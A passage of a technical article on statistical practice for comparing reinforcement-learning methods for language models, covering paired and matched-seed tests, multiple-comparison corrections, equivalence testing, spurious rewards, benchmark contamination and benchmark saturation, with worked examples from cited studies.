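So far the two scores have had independent errors. When they share a source of variation, part of it cancels in the difference:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The last term is twice the covariance of those errors. If both standard errors equal σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Compared with uncorrelated errors, a correlation of 0.9 reduces this variance by 90%, and a negative correlation increases it.

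Two models' scores on the same problems usually have a strong positive correlation, because hard problems are hard for both. A paired comparison uses this correlation by subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's on each problem and calculating a standard error from the differences. R1-Distill's avg@32 on AIME 2024 had a standard error of 6.8 points, nearly all from the choice of problems. If a second model has the same standard error and the correlation is 0.9, the difference between the models must be 19 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only 6 in a paired one.

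In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) found a significant difference that an unpaired analysis would have missed. They asked models to find five grammatical features in 100 interview excerpts. They compared prompts that a separate model had drafted and the researchers had finalised by hand with prompts that each tested model wrote for itself. With the two kinds of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.84 and 0.91, with overlapping intervals of 0.78 to 0.89 and 0.86 to 0.94. If these scores were independent, the interval for the difference would be about −0.003 to 0.133, which includes zero. The researchers instead kept the scores paired by drawing the same excerpts for both prompts in every bootstrap resample. Their interval for the difference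 was 0.011 to 0.120, which excludes zero even at the stricter 99% level. The widths of these intervals imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two scores.

When each model gives one answer per problem, McNemar's test can also assess the difference. It ignores the problems that both models get right or both get wrong, and checks whether one model solves more of the remaining problems than chance would explain if each model were equally likely to solve them.

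Pairing by problem removes variation in difficulty but not the variation between training runs.

### Matched training seeds

Researchers can also pair training runs by giving the two methods the same seeds. If a seed raises both methods' scores, the shared increase cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For three or more pairs, a paired t interval is the mean difference plus or minus the standard error times a critical value from the t distribution. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

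There is less reason to expect a strong correlation here. In reinforcement learning, a seed may fix the order of the problems, the first random draws for the rollouts and the initial values of any newly added weights. But two methods make different updates from the first batch, so their models soon assign different probabilities to the next token. The same random number can then produce a different token, and the rollouts diverge. After a few steps, the two runs may share only the problem order.

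The drawback of pairing is that it halves the degrees of freedom, which raises the t test's threshold. With three runs per method, an unpaired test has four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.78 standard errors, while a paired test has two and a threshold of 4.30. Pairing therefore narrows a typical interval only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.6. With ten runs per method, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough.

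Two studies with three matched seeds show how much can depend on this choice. Fu and colleagues trained VEPO and GRPO with seeds 0, 1 and 2. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, used seeds 7, 42 and 123 to compare GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that sorts correct answers by the kinds of mathematical steps they contain and gives more credit to the rarer kinds. They tested it on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with 256 answers to each. All figures except the correlations are in percentage points:

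| Comparison with GRPO | Difference for each seed | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VEPO, 1.5B model, six-test average | +2.1, +2.4, +2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 0.98 |
| VEPO, 7B model, six-test average | +2.3, +2.4, +1.9 | 1.5 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 0.81 |
| Cue-GRPO, AIME pass@1 | −0.1, +1.0, −0.5 | −1.8 to 2.1 | −0.8 to 1.1 | −1.0 |
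| Cue-GRPO, AIME pass@256 | +3.4, +4.4, +2.3 | 0.8 to 6.0 | −3.0 to 9.7 | 0.97 |

VEPO's lead holds under each method of analysis, because every interval excludes zero. Readers therefore don't need to decide whether the seeds made the runs similar. The correlation of 0.98 suggests that the seeds did, but three pairs of unrelated runs would give a correlation at least that high about 6% of the time.

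For Cue-GRPO, the correlation between paired runs is almost −1 for pass@1 and almost +1 for pass@256, even though both metrics come from the same six checkpoints. Correlations estimated from three pairs are nearly useless, since unrelated runs would produce a correlation above 0.97 or below −0.97 16% of the time. The gain in pass@256 is significant only in a paired test. Such a test is legitimate because Cao and colleagues matched the seeds, but the result is fragile because the gains are 3, 4 and 2 problems out of 90.

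There is no sign of a consistent gain at pass@1. The paper's main results come from seed 42, which had the largest gain at both pass@1 and pass@256. Cao and colleagues concluded from that run that the method improved accuracy with many attempts without reducing it with few. The results from the other two seeds don't settle whether this is true. Cao and colleagues report those results in full, and conclude that the benefit is most reliable with many attempts.

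They also ran a paired comparison of the two methods by problem for seed 42. Cue-GRPO gave more correct answers on 29 problems, GRPO gave more on 15, and they tied on 46, with a p-value of 0.049. On average, Cue-GRPO gave 2.52 more correct answers per problem out of 256, with an interval of 1.14 to 4.09, which is a gain of 1.0 percentage point with an interval of about 0.4 to 1.6. The gain from another training run could easily fall outside this interval, and the gains from both of the other runs did.

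Before seeing the results, a researcher should decide whether to pair the runs. Calculating both the paired and unpaired intervals and reporting the narrower one would give more false alarms than the stated 5%.

### Pooling questions from several runs

Because training runs take so much compute, researchers may treat test questions, rather than training runs, as their samples. Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026) did this in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* for NC-GRPO, which adds noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt for half of the rollouts in each group. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems, then tested it on five other sets of questions. NC-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.0 points with one seed and 0.7 with another. McNemar's test gave p = 0.0007 for the first seed and 0.090 for the second. Pooling the 21,342 question records from both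 seeds gave p = 0.00027.

A paired t test on the two differences gives p = 0.11 and an interval of −1.1 to 2.8 points. Both p-values are correct, but they come from tests of different hypotheses. The pooled test shows that these two NC-GRPO checkpoints are more accurate than the two GRPO checkpoints on questions of this kind. The t test checks whether NC-GRPO would produce better checkpoints on average if someone trained many more of them, and two pairs of runs provide very little information about that.

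The pooled test can be very misleading for the broader claim. Suppose two identical methods have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, and any two checkpoints disagree on 12% of 10,000 questions. McNemar's test then gives a significant result whenever two checkpoints differ by more than about 0.7 points, which happens about a third of the time. Pooling two seeds leaves this false-alarm rate unchanged, because the spread of the average difference and the threshold shrink by the same proportion. With 100,000 questions the rate would be 76%, because the test would detect smaller accidental differences between checkpoints. Pooling also counts each question twice, as if the two records were independent.

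Jerge and colleagues state that their tests measure differences between models, not variation between seeds, and they describe two seeds as only an indication of that variation. Averages over the five question sets differed by at most 0.4 points between seeds of the same method. If so small a spread is typical, the gain is probably real. But their other results raise some doubt. Single runs at four noise levels averaged 53.0, 52.4, 50.7 and 53.5, compared with 52.0 for GRPO. The third noise level did worse than GRPO almost entirely because of one question set. Either the method's effect depends very irregularly on the noise level, or runs vary more than they did between the two seeds.

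A better analysis treats each run as a separate unit. The researcher averages over all the questions to get one difference per seed, then tests those differences. Having many questions still makes each difference more precise. A mixed model can use all the individual answers, but it also needs more than two runs.

### Counting wins

Papers with a few matched seeds often stress that the new method won on every seed. The sign test gives the probability of such a result if the methods are equally good. In that case each seed is a coin toss, so with three seeds, one method or the other will win all three with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

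| Seeds, all won by the same method | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

A method therefore needs at least six wins out of six for p to fall below 0.05. Lin's four wins out of five give p = 0.375.

The t test can find significance with three pairs because it also uses the size and consistency of the differences. For Cue-GRPO's pass@256, it gives p = 0.03 where the sign test gives 0.25. That extra power depends on the differences being roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with three values. The sign test doesn't assume this, and one collapsed run can't distort it much. However, it treats a loss of 40 points the same as a loss of 0.1.

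An unpaired test that uses only ranks can reach significance with eight training runs in total, while the sign test needs twelve. If each method has four runs and all four of one method's scores are higher than all four of the other's, the p-value is 2/70 = 0.029.

VEPO won all six comparisons, with three seeds at each of two model sizes. The six wins support a claim about the two sizes together, but not a separate claim about each. Wins on several benchmarks are weaker evidence than wins with several seeds. If one checkpoint beats another on six mathematics tests, the same lucky training run may explain all six results.

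### Testing many things at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. With six independent tests of equally good methods, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With 15 tests, it is 54%. A paper can easily include this many tests if it compares several variants on several benchmarks, or compares learning curves at every saved checkpoint.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

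Jerge and colleagues found that NC-GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 2.5 points on one benchmark (p = 0.023) and lowered it by 2.1 on another (p = 0.014). Neither change is significant after correcting for the six benchmarks they tested, and the average over the five benchmarks outside the training domain did not change. If they had reported only the first benchmark, they would have reported a significant gain, but they list all six and note that they ran about 15 tests without correction. The pooled p-value for the larger model would remain significant after correcting for 15 tests, but it applies only to the checkpoints tested.

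Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained GRPO and C3PO with three seeds each. The average gain across six benchmarks was 0.89 points, with p = 0.027 in a paired t test. They also singled out AIME 2024, where the gain was 1.8 points with p = 0.023, but they mention no correction for testing six benchmarks. A Bonferroni correction would raise that p-value to 0.14.

The AIME result is doubtful for another reason. With three pairs, a mean gain of 1.8 points and a p-value of 0.023 imply that the differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. But each AIME 2024 score in the paper's main results has a standard error of 2.9 points from sampling eight answers per problem. If the repeated runs also used eight answers, sampling alone should give the differences a standard deviation of about 4 points, and three differences would be as close together as these only about 1.4% of the time. So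 the p-value is probably small because the standard deviation happened to be small, which is more likely when a result is chosen as the most significant of six benchmarks. A standard error based on the expected variation would be about 2.4 points, which is larger than the gain.

Correcting for six comparisons raises the number of runs needed for 80% power by about half, according to the power formula. With very few runs, the correction makes significance much harder to reach. A paired t test on three seeds then needs a difference of 10.9 standard errors, up from 4.3 without correction. VEPO's average gains would pass even the corrected threshold, at 22 standard errors for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

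Researchers can avoid much of this loss of statistical power by choosing one main comparison before training, such as the average over all the benchmarks at a fixed step, and treating the rest as exploratory. De Timmerman and colleagues named five comparisons in advance and corrected only for those. In a separate experiment, a rater chose between different models' continuations of the same conversation. Gemini with reasoning beat Gemini without it in most of the decisive trials, but correcting for three comparisons raised the p-value from about 0.024 to 0.071, and De Timmerman and colleagues described the improvement only tentatively.

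The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when the tests are closely related. Ten checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so the chance of at least one false alarm in ten comparisons between two learning curves is between 5% and 40%. It is easier to fix the checkpoint in advance, or choose it on validation problems, and make one comparison.

### When no difference is not equality

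A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. If the runs in Lin's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model were independent, the widths of the two intervals imply an interval of about −12 to 16 points for the difference. The data behind "parity" are therefore compatible with anything from CARE losing nearly all of the model's accuracy to CARE more than doubling it.

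To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The data support equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin in both directions. This is the same as the usual procedure of running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, to rule out a larger difference in either direction.

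Fu and colleagues, for example, compared VEPO with AEPO, a variant that holds the randomness of the model's output near a target, on the average pass@32 of their 7-billion-parameter models. VEPO led by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval of −0.3 to 1.1 for the difference. The corresponding 90% interval is about −0.2 to 1.0.

| Claim | Supported? |
| --- | --- |
| VEPO is better than AEPO | No, because the interval includes zero |
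| They are equal to within 0.5 points | No, because the lead could be 1 point |
| They are equal to within 1 point | Too close to call from rounded figures |
| They are equal to within 1.5 points | Yes |
| VEPO is at most 0.5 points worse | Yes |

The last claim is a non-inferiority claim, so testing it requires only the lower end of the interval. This is often the relevant claim when a new method is simpler or uses less compute than the old one. Fu and colleagues say the result supports competitiveness but not significant superiority, which fits these figures. The conclusion applies only to pass@32. The same models scored 61.1 and 59.3 in average accuracy on single answers.

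The right margin depends on the decision. A laboratory might accept a 1-point loss from a method that halves its training time. But a paper that claims a 1-point gain can't treat 1 point as negligible when it reports that its ablations (versions with one component removed) perform the same as the full method. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose one wide enough to contain almost any interval.

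Showing equivalence takes about as many runs as detecting a difference of the same size. If two methods are equal and each has a standard deviation of σ between runs, a researcher needs about 17σ²/δ² runs per method for an 80% chance of showing that they are within a margin of δ. With σ and δ both at 1 point, that is 17 or 18 runs each. If σ is 0.5 points and δ is still 1 point, it is about five, or slightly more because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same runs. Most comparisons of reinforcement learning methods use three runs or fewer, so when they find no difference, the interval is the most useful thing to report.

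## Whether a ranking holds on other models, problems and tasks

Even if a study matches compute, tunes its baseline and trains ten runs per method, its ranking may hold only for the starting model, training data and tests it used. More seeds can't show whether it holds more widely, because every run shares those choices. The only way to check is to change them and compare the methods again.

### Eight methods at four model sizes

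Li did this for model size and task in the OXRL study, which comprised about 240 runs. In the core comparison, Li trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with eight methods that shared the same optimiser and software. Besides supervised fine-tuning (SFT), these were DPO and three related methods (IPO, KTO and SimPO), which learn from fixed answers, and three GRPO variants (SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO), which generate rollouts. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent:

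| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – | – |
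| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – | – |

The five methods that Li ran at 7B rank in almost exactly the reverse of their order at 1.5B. SimPO moves from last to first. SFT drops from first to last, so anyone who chose a method from the 1.5B results would have picked the worst of the five for the 7B model.

Model size may not be the whole reason for the reversal, which depends partly on how answers are graded. The main scores count only answers in the requested form. Li also graded the same outputs with a lenient rule that accepts other forms. At 7B, this cut SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to 0.7 and put DPO first. At 1.5B, both rules gave the same order. SFT therefore drops from first at 1.5B to last at 7B under either rule, but SimPO ranks first at 7B only when answers must be in the requested form.

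The grading rule matters even more at 3B. The starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. SFT raised the strict score to about 18% but lowered the lenient score to 44.3%, nearly 19 points below the starting model. Li attributes the jump in scores between 3B and 7B to scale and ranks scale as by far the most important factor, at about 50 points, but much of that jump is probably a change in answer format.

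The training also differed at 7B, where Li used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. At 3B, Li tried both LoRA and full training and found little difference, but those scores mostly reflect format, so they are weak evidence about 7B. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, but Li used the same rate for both, so SFT may have gained only 0.6 points at 7B because it barely changed the model. All the 7B scores also date from before Li fixed the seed bug, so each comes from a single run.

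### The same checkpoints on other tasks

Li then tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Their scores had ranged over 19.3 points on GSM8K, from 38.7 for SimPO to 58.0 for SGRPO, but ranged over only 0.54 points on MATH, from 26.50 to 27.04. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' average scores differed by at most 0.47 points, and all were within 0.3 points of the starting model's average.

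SimPO moved from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, and SGRPO from first to fourth, but the MATH ranking means very little. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of 5,000 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.45 points, about as large as the whole range of MATH scores. The results show more clearly that an advantage of many points on the training task can disappear on a harder task in the same subject. Li suggests that the choice of method mattered mainly where the form of the answer affected the score.

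In the separate comparison of DPO variants, Li trained each one at 1.5B with its published default settings, and none significantly beat plain DPO after correction. The best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with p = 0.013 against a threshold of 0.0026. ORPO may well still be better, since an uncorrected 95% interval for its lead is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. It also combines preference learning with SFT, and SFT alone beat DPO by 5.3 points in the core comparison. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

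Li concludes that the choice of loss function, the formula that turns graded answers into an update, makes a difference of only about 1 point. Khatri and colleagues found that it can change the maximum accuracy that training approaches. Both could be right, because the studies differ so much. Li trained DPO variants on fixed answers in runs of less than half an hour, while Khatri and colleagues compared losses on fresh rollouts over thousands of GPU-hours.

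Li's three rollout-based methods also differ mainly in their loss, and at 1.5B parameters they scored from 5.2% to 58.0%. This range isn't clean evidence that the loss has a large effect either, because Li tested GSPO and CISPO after only one pass through the data. CISPO also clipped 73–85% of its tokens and produced undefined values, which suggests unsuitable settings or a bug.

### Rewards that work on one family of models

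All of Li's models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which is also the usual starting point for other reinforcement learning studies. Relying on one family is risky, as Shao and colleagues showed when they followed their Qwen2.5-Math experiments by training eight more models with the same rewards. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, including the reward for wrong answers. On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers nearly always left accuracy flat or lowered it.

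They also reran two published methods on all these families. TTRL rewards answers that agree with the model's own majority vote, and the other method trains on a single example. Both performed as well as training on correct answers when they started from Qwen models, but with few exceptions they failed on the other families. Someone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that training doesn't need correct answers.

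Tolerance for grading errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

### Why random rewards can help

The leading explanation for how random rewards change a model is GRPO's clipping. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally on average, but clipping blocks upward pushes once the probability has risen by 20% and downward pushes once it has fallen by 20%. The remaining pushes move the probability back toward its starting value. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two corrections balance. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability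 can reach, so GRPO corrects only decreases, and random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

It is less clear what spurious rewards strengthen in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing Python code that it can't run. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, and 60.9% of those answers were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90%. If the two accuracies stayed the same, this would lift the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. That is 8 of the 21 points the model gained from random rewards, so the habit can explain only part of the gain.

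*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gain mainly to contamination, meaning that test problems were in the data the model learned from before reinforcement learning. To test for this, the researchers showed each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. This table gives the share of problems for which the model reproduced the hidden text exactly:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
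| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. Such a gap is hard to explain without memorization. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Given 80% of each problem's text, it answered 58.2% of MATH-500 correctly and none of AIME 2025. On factual questions outside mathematics, Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing the text, so they aren't simply better at guessing how a question ends.

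The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it could not have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions of a chosen length. They used 5-step and 10-step expressions, with 700 of each for training and 300 of each for validation. Because the answers were long decimals, the reward gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and with inverted rewards performance collapsed.

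This shows that random rewards don't help Qwen on every kind of mathematics. It is weaker evidence that memory explains the gains on MATH-500, because the two tasks differ in other ways besides novelty. For example, writing code without running it may help with a word problem but not with a ten-step calculation with decimals.

Other studies support different parts of each account:

- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memory, and reports the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. It also found a marginal gain on the fresh LiveMathBench, on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so memory may not explain everything.
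- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama gains from spurious rewards on two logic tasks, although it almost never writes code. The explanation offered there is that such rewards work when a model is already well suited to the task.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and make little use of information in the rewards. It also argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, but this doesn't rule out leaked test problems.
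- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2's development on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. They learned differently, so the explanation must lie partly in the model that learns.

A researcher can compare methods without settling this dispute by adding one run with random rewards, from the same starting model and on the same tests. That run measures how much accuracy can rise without any information about which answers are right. If it achieves most of GRPO's gain, a new variant's 2-point lead on the same test is weak evidence that the variant learns better from correct answers.

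### How a leaked test distorts a comparison

Contamination can bias a comparison even when two methods start from the same model, because one may improve the model's recall of leaked answers more than the other. Suppose a third of a test's problems have leaked, and GRPO and a new variant each solve 30% of the unseen ones. The variant makes the model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, so it gets 90% of the leaked problems right, while GRPO gets 60%. The variant scores 50% overall and GRPO 40%, although neither is better at new problems.

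A leak can also hide a real improvement. If both methods get 90% of the leaked problems right but the variant solves 36% of the unseen ones instead of 30%, its 6-point advantage shrinks to 4 points on the whole test. A leak is especially likely to hide the benefit of a method that encourages a model to explore new approaches, because recalling a known solution requires no exploration.

Shao and colleagues' results on AIME are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, two-thirds of the 15.3-point gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Shao and colleagues describe the AIME results as noisy.

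### What a fresh contest fixes

The simplest protection is a contest that took place after the starting model's release. Yeo and colleagues used the 2026 AIME and HMMT contests to test models trained from Qwen3, which came out in 2025. This table gives their method EAPO's lead over GRPO in avg@32, in percentage points:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
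| Qwen3-4B-Base | +7.7 | +6.7 | +8.2 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +8.7 | +5.9 | +7.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | +0.8 | +3.1 | +1.9 | −0.5 |

EAPO's lead is about as large on the 2026 contests as on AIME 2024 when training starts from the two base models, so leaked problems are unlikely to explain it. The starting model matters much more. EAPO leads by only 1 to 2 points on average when training starts from Qwen3-4B or the Olmo model, which had already been trained to reason. Its lead over the next-best method, RLRT, is also much smaller from the 8-billion-parameter base model than from the 4-billion one, and RLRT was ahead on AIME 2025. Each figure compares single training runs, so some of the smaller leads could be luck.

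Once a contest's problems and solutions are on the internet, later models may be trained on them. *USA* (2026), a paper about training language agents, tests models on HMMT February 2026 and notes that such a recent contest can reduce the risk of contamination for models whose training data predate it. The test's 33 problems come from MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, which checked the transcriptions by hand and left out problems that ask for a proof or a construction.

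Fresh contests are also small, and removing contaminated problems shrinks a pooled test. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) combined the AIME contests of 2022 to 2025 with the first paper of 2026, which gave 135 problems. The decontaminated version has only 80, including two from 2022 and four from 2023. It keeps all 30 from AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could partly recite. Searching for overlaps works only on data that a researcher can inspect, and people outside a model's developer usually can't inspect all of its training data.

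The cost in precision follows from the earlier example of a paired comparison, which assumed R1-Distill's spread on AIME 2024 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two models. Counting only the choice of problems, a lead must reach about this size to be significant:

| Test | Problems | Smallest significant lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 5.9 points |
| AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 | 63 | 4.1 points |
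| AIME 2022–2026, decontaminated | 80 | 3.6 points |
| AIME 2022–2026, all problems | 135 | 2.8 points |

Testing only on AIME 2026 instead of the full pool removes most of the risk of contamination. But researchers can't then confirm that a 3-point gain would hold on new problems, no matter how many answers they sample or training runs they do.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Even a large, fresh test is little use if the models solve nearly all of it or nearly none. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe the chance that a model solves a problem with the formula

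$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - d)}}$$

Here θ is the model's capability, d is the problem's difficulty and α sets how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones. The curve is steepest where p is 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

Suppose α is 1, every problem is equally difficult and a new method raises θ by 0.5. A model that started at 50% rises to 62.2%, a gain of 12 points. A model that started at 95% rises to 96.9%, and one that started at 3% rises to 4.9%, so the same improvement in θ adds only about 2 points. Answers vary less near the extremes, which partly offsets the smaller gain, but detecting the improvement there still takes nearly seven times as many answers as at 50%.

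Yeo and colleagues report scores near both ends of the scale. Before any further training, Qwen3-4B already averaged 95.2% on AMC 2023 and solved all 40 problems at least once in 32 attempts. It also solved all 40 after training with each method, so we can't use pass@32 to rank the methods. At the other end, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 5.8% on HMMT 2026, and after training with GRPO, EntropyAdv or HAPO it scored between 5.1% and 6.0%. We can't tell from those scores whether the three methods are equally good or the problems are too hard for the model.

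A benchmark may fail to detect a small improvement even when a model's average score is near 50%. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, a small improvement won't change its result on any of them. The benchmark's sensitivity depends on how many problems the model solves some of the time.

### Where the strongest models stand

AIME is now too easy for the strongest models. MathArena has moved all its competition tests, including AIME 2026, out of its active collection, and Dekoninck and colleagues give saturation and contamination as the reasons. Older tests such as MATH-500 became too easy earlier. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rates tests by comparing the spread of the top models' scores with the uncertainty of the evaluation. On its index, where values near 1 mean that noise hides the differences between models, MATH-500 scores 0.92 and Humanity's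 Last Exam, a much harder test, scores 0.22. Developers of frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have stopped reporting MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which also cautions that a developer may omit a test for reasons other than saturation.

One replacement is a collection of the hardest contest problems. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) supplements AIME 2026 with two sets from MathArena. Apex has 12 problems from 2025 contests that the best models of the time could not solve, and Apex Shortlist has 48 on which those models scored about 50%. Each Apex problem is worth 8.3 points, so its scores are even coarser than AIME's. MathArena has since retired both sets.

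MathArena's active tests now use questions from recent research papers. One of them, ArXivMath, asks for final answers. It gets a new edition every month or so, and MathArena withdraws each edition after three months. In the autumn of 2026 it had 157 active questions, about five times as many as AIME. But GPT-6.1 Sol already scored 96.5% on the August edition and 90.4% on October's, so this test too is becoming too easy to separate the very best models.

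A test that is useless for GPT-6.1 Sol may still suit a study of reinforcement learning on small models. Before further training, Qwen3-4B scored 60.6% on AIME 2026 and the Olmo model 66.3%, both in the range where a real improvement is easy to detect. Easier problems would be more informative for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 6.8%. It scored 43.0% on Yeo and colleagues' 134 hard problems from MATH-500, which are suitable in difficulty and number, but related Qwen models appear to remember MATH-500. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems from the training collection, which makes a large enough test of suitable difficulty. This keeps the problems out of the reinforcement learning, but the starting model may have seen them before.
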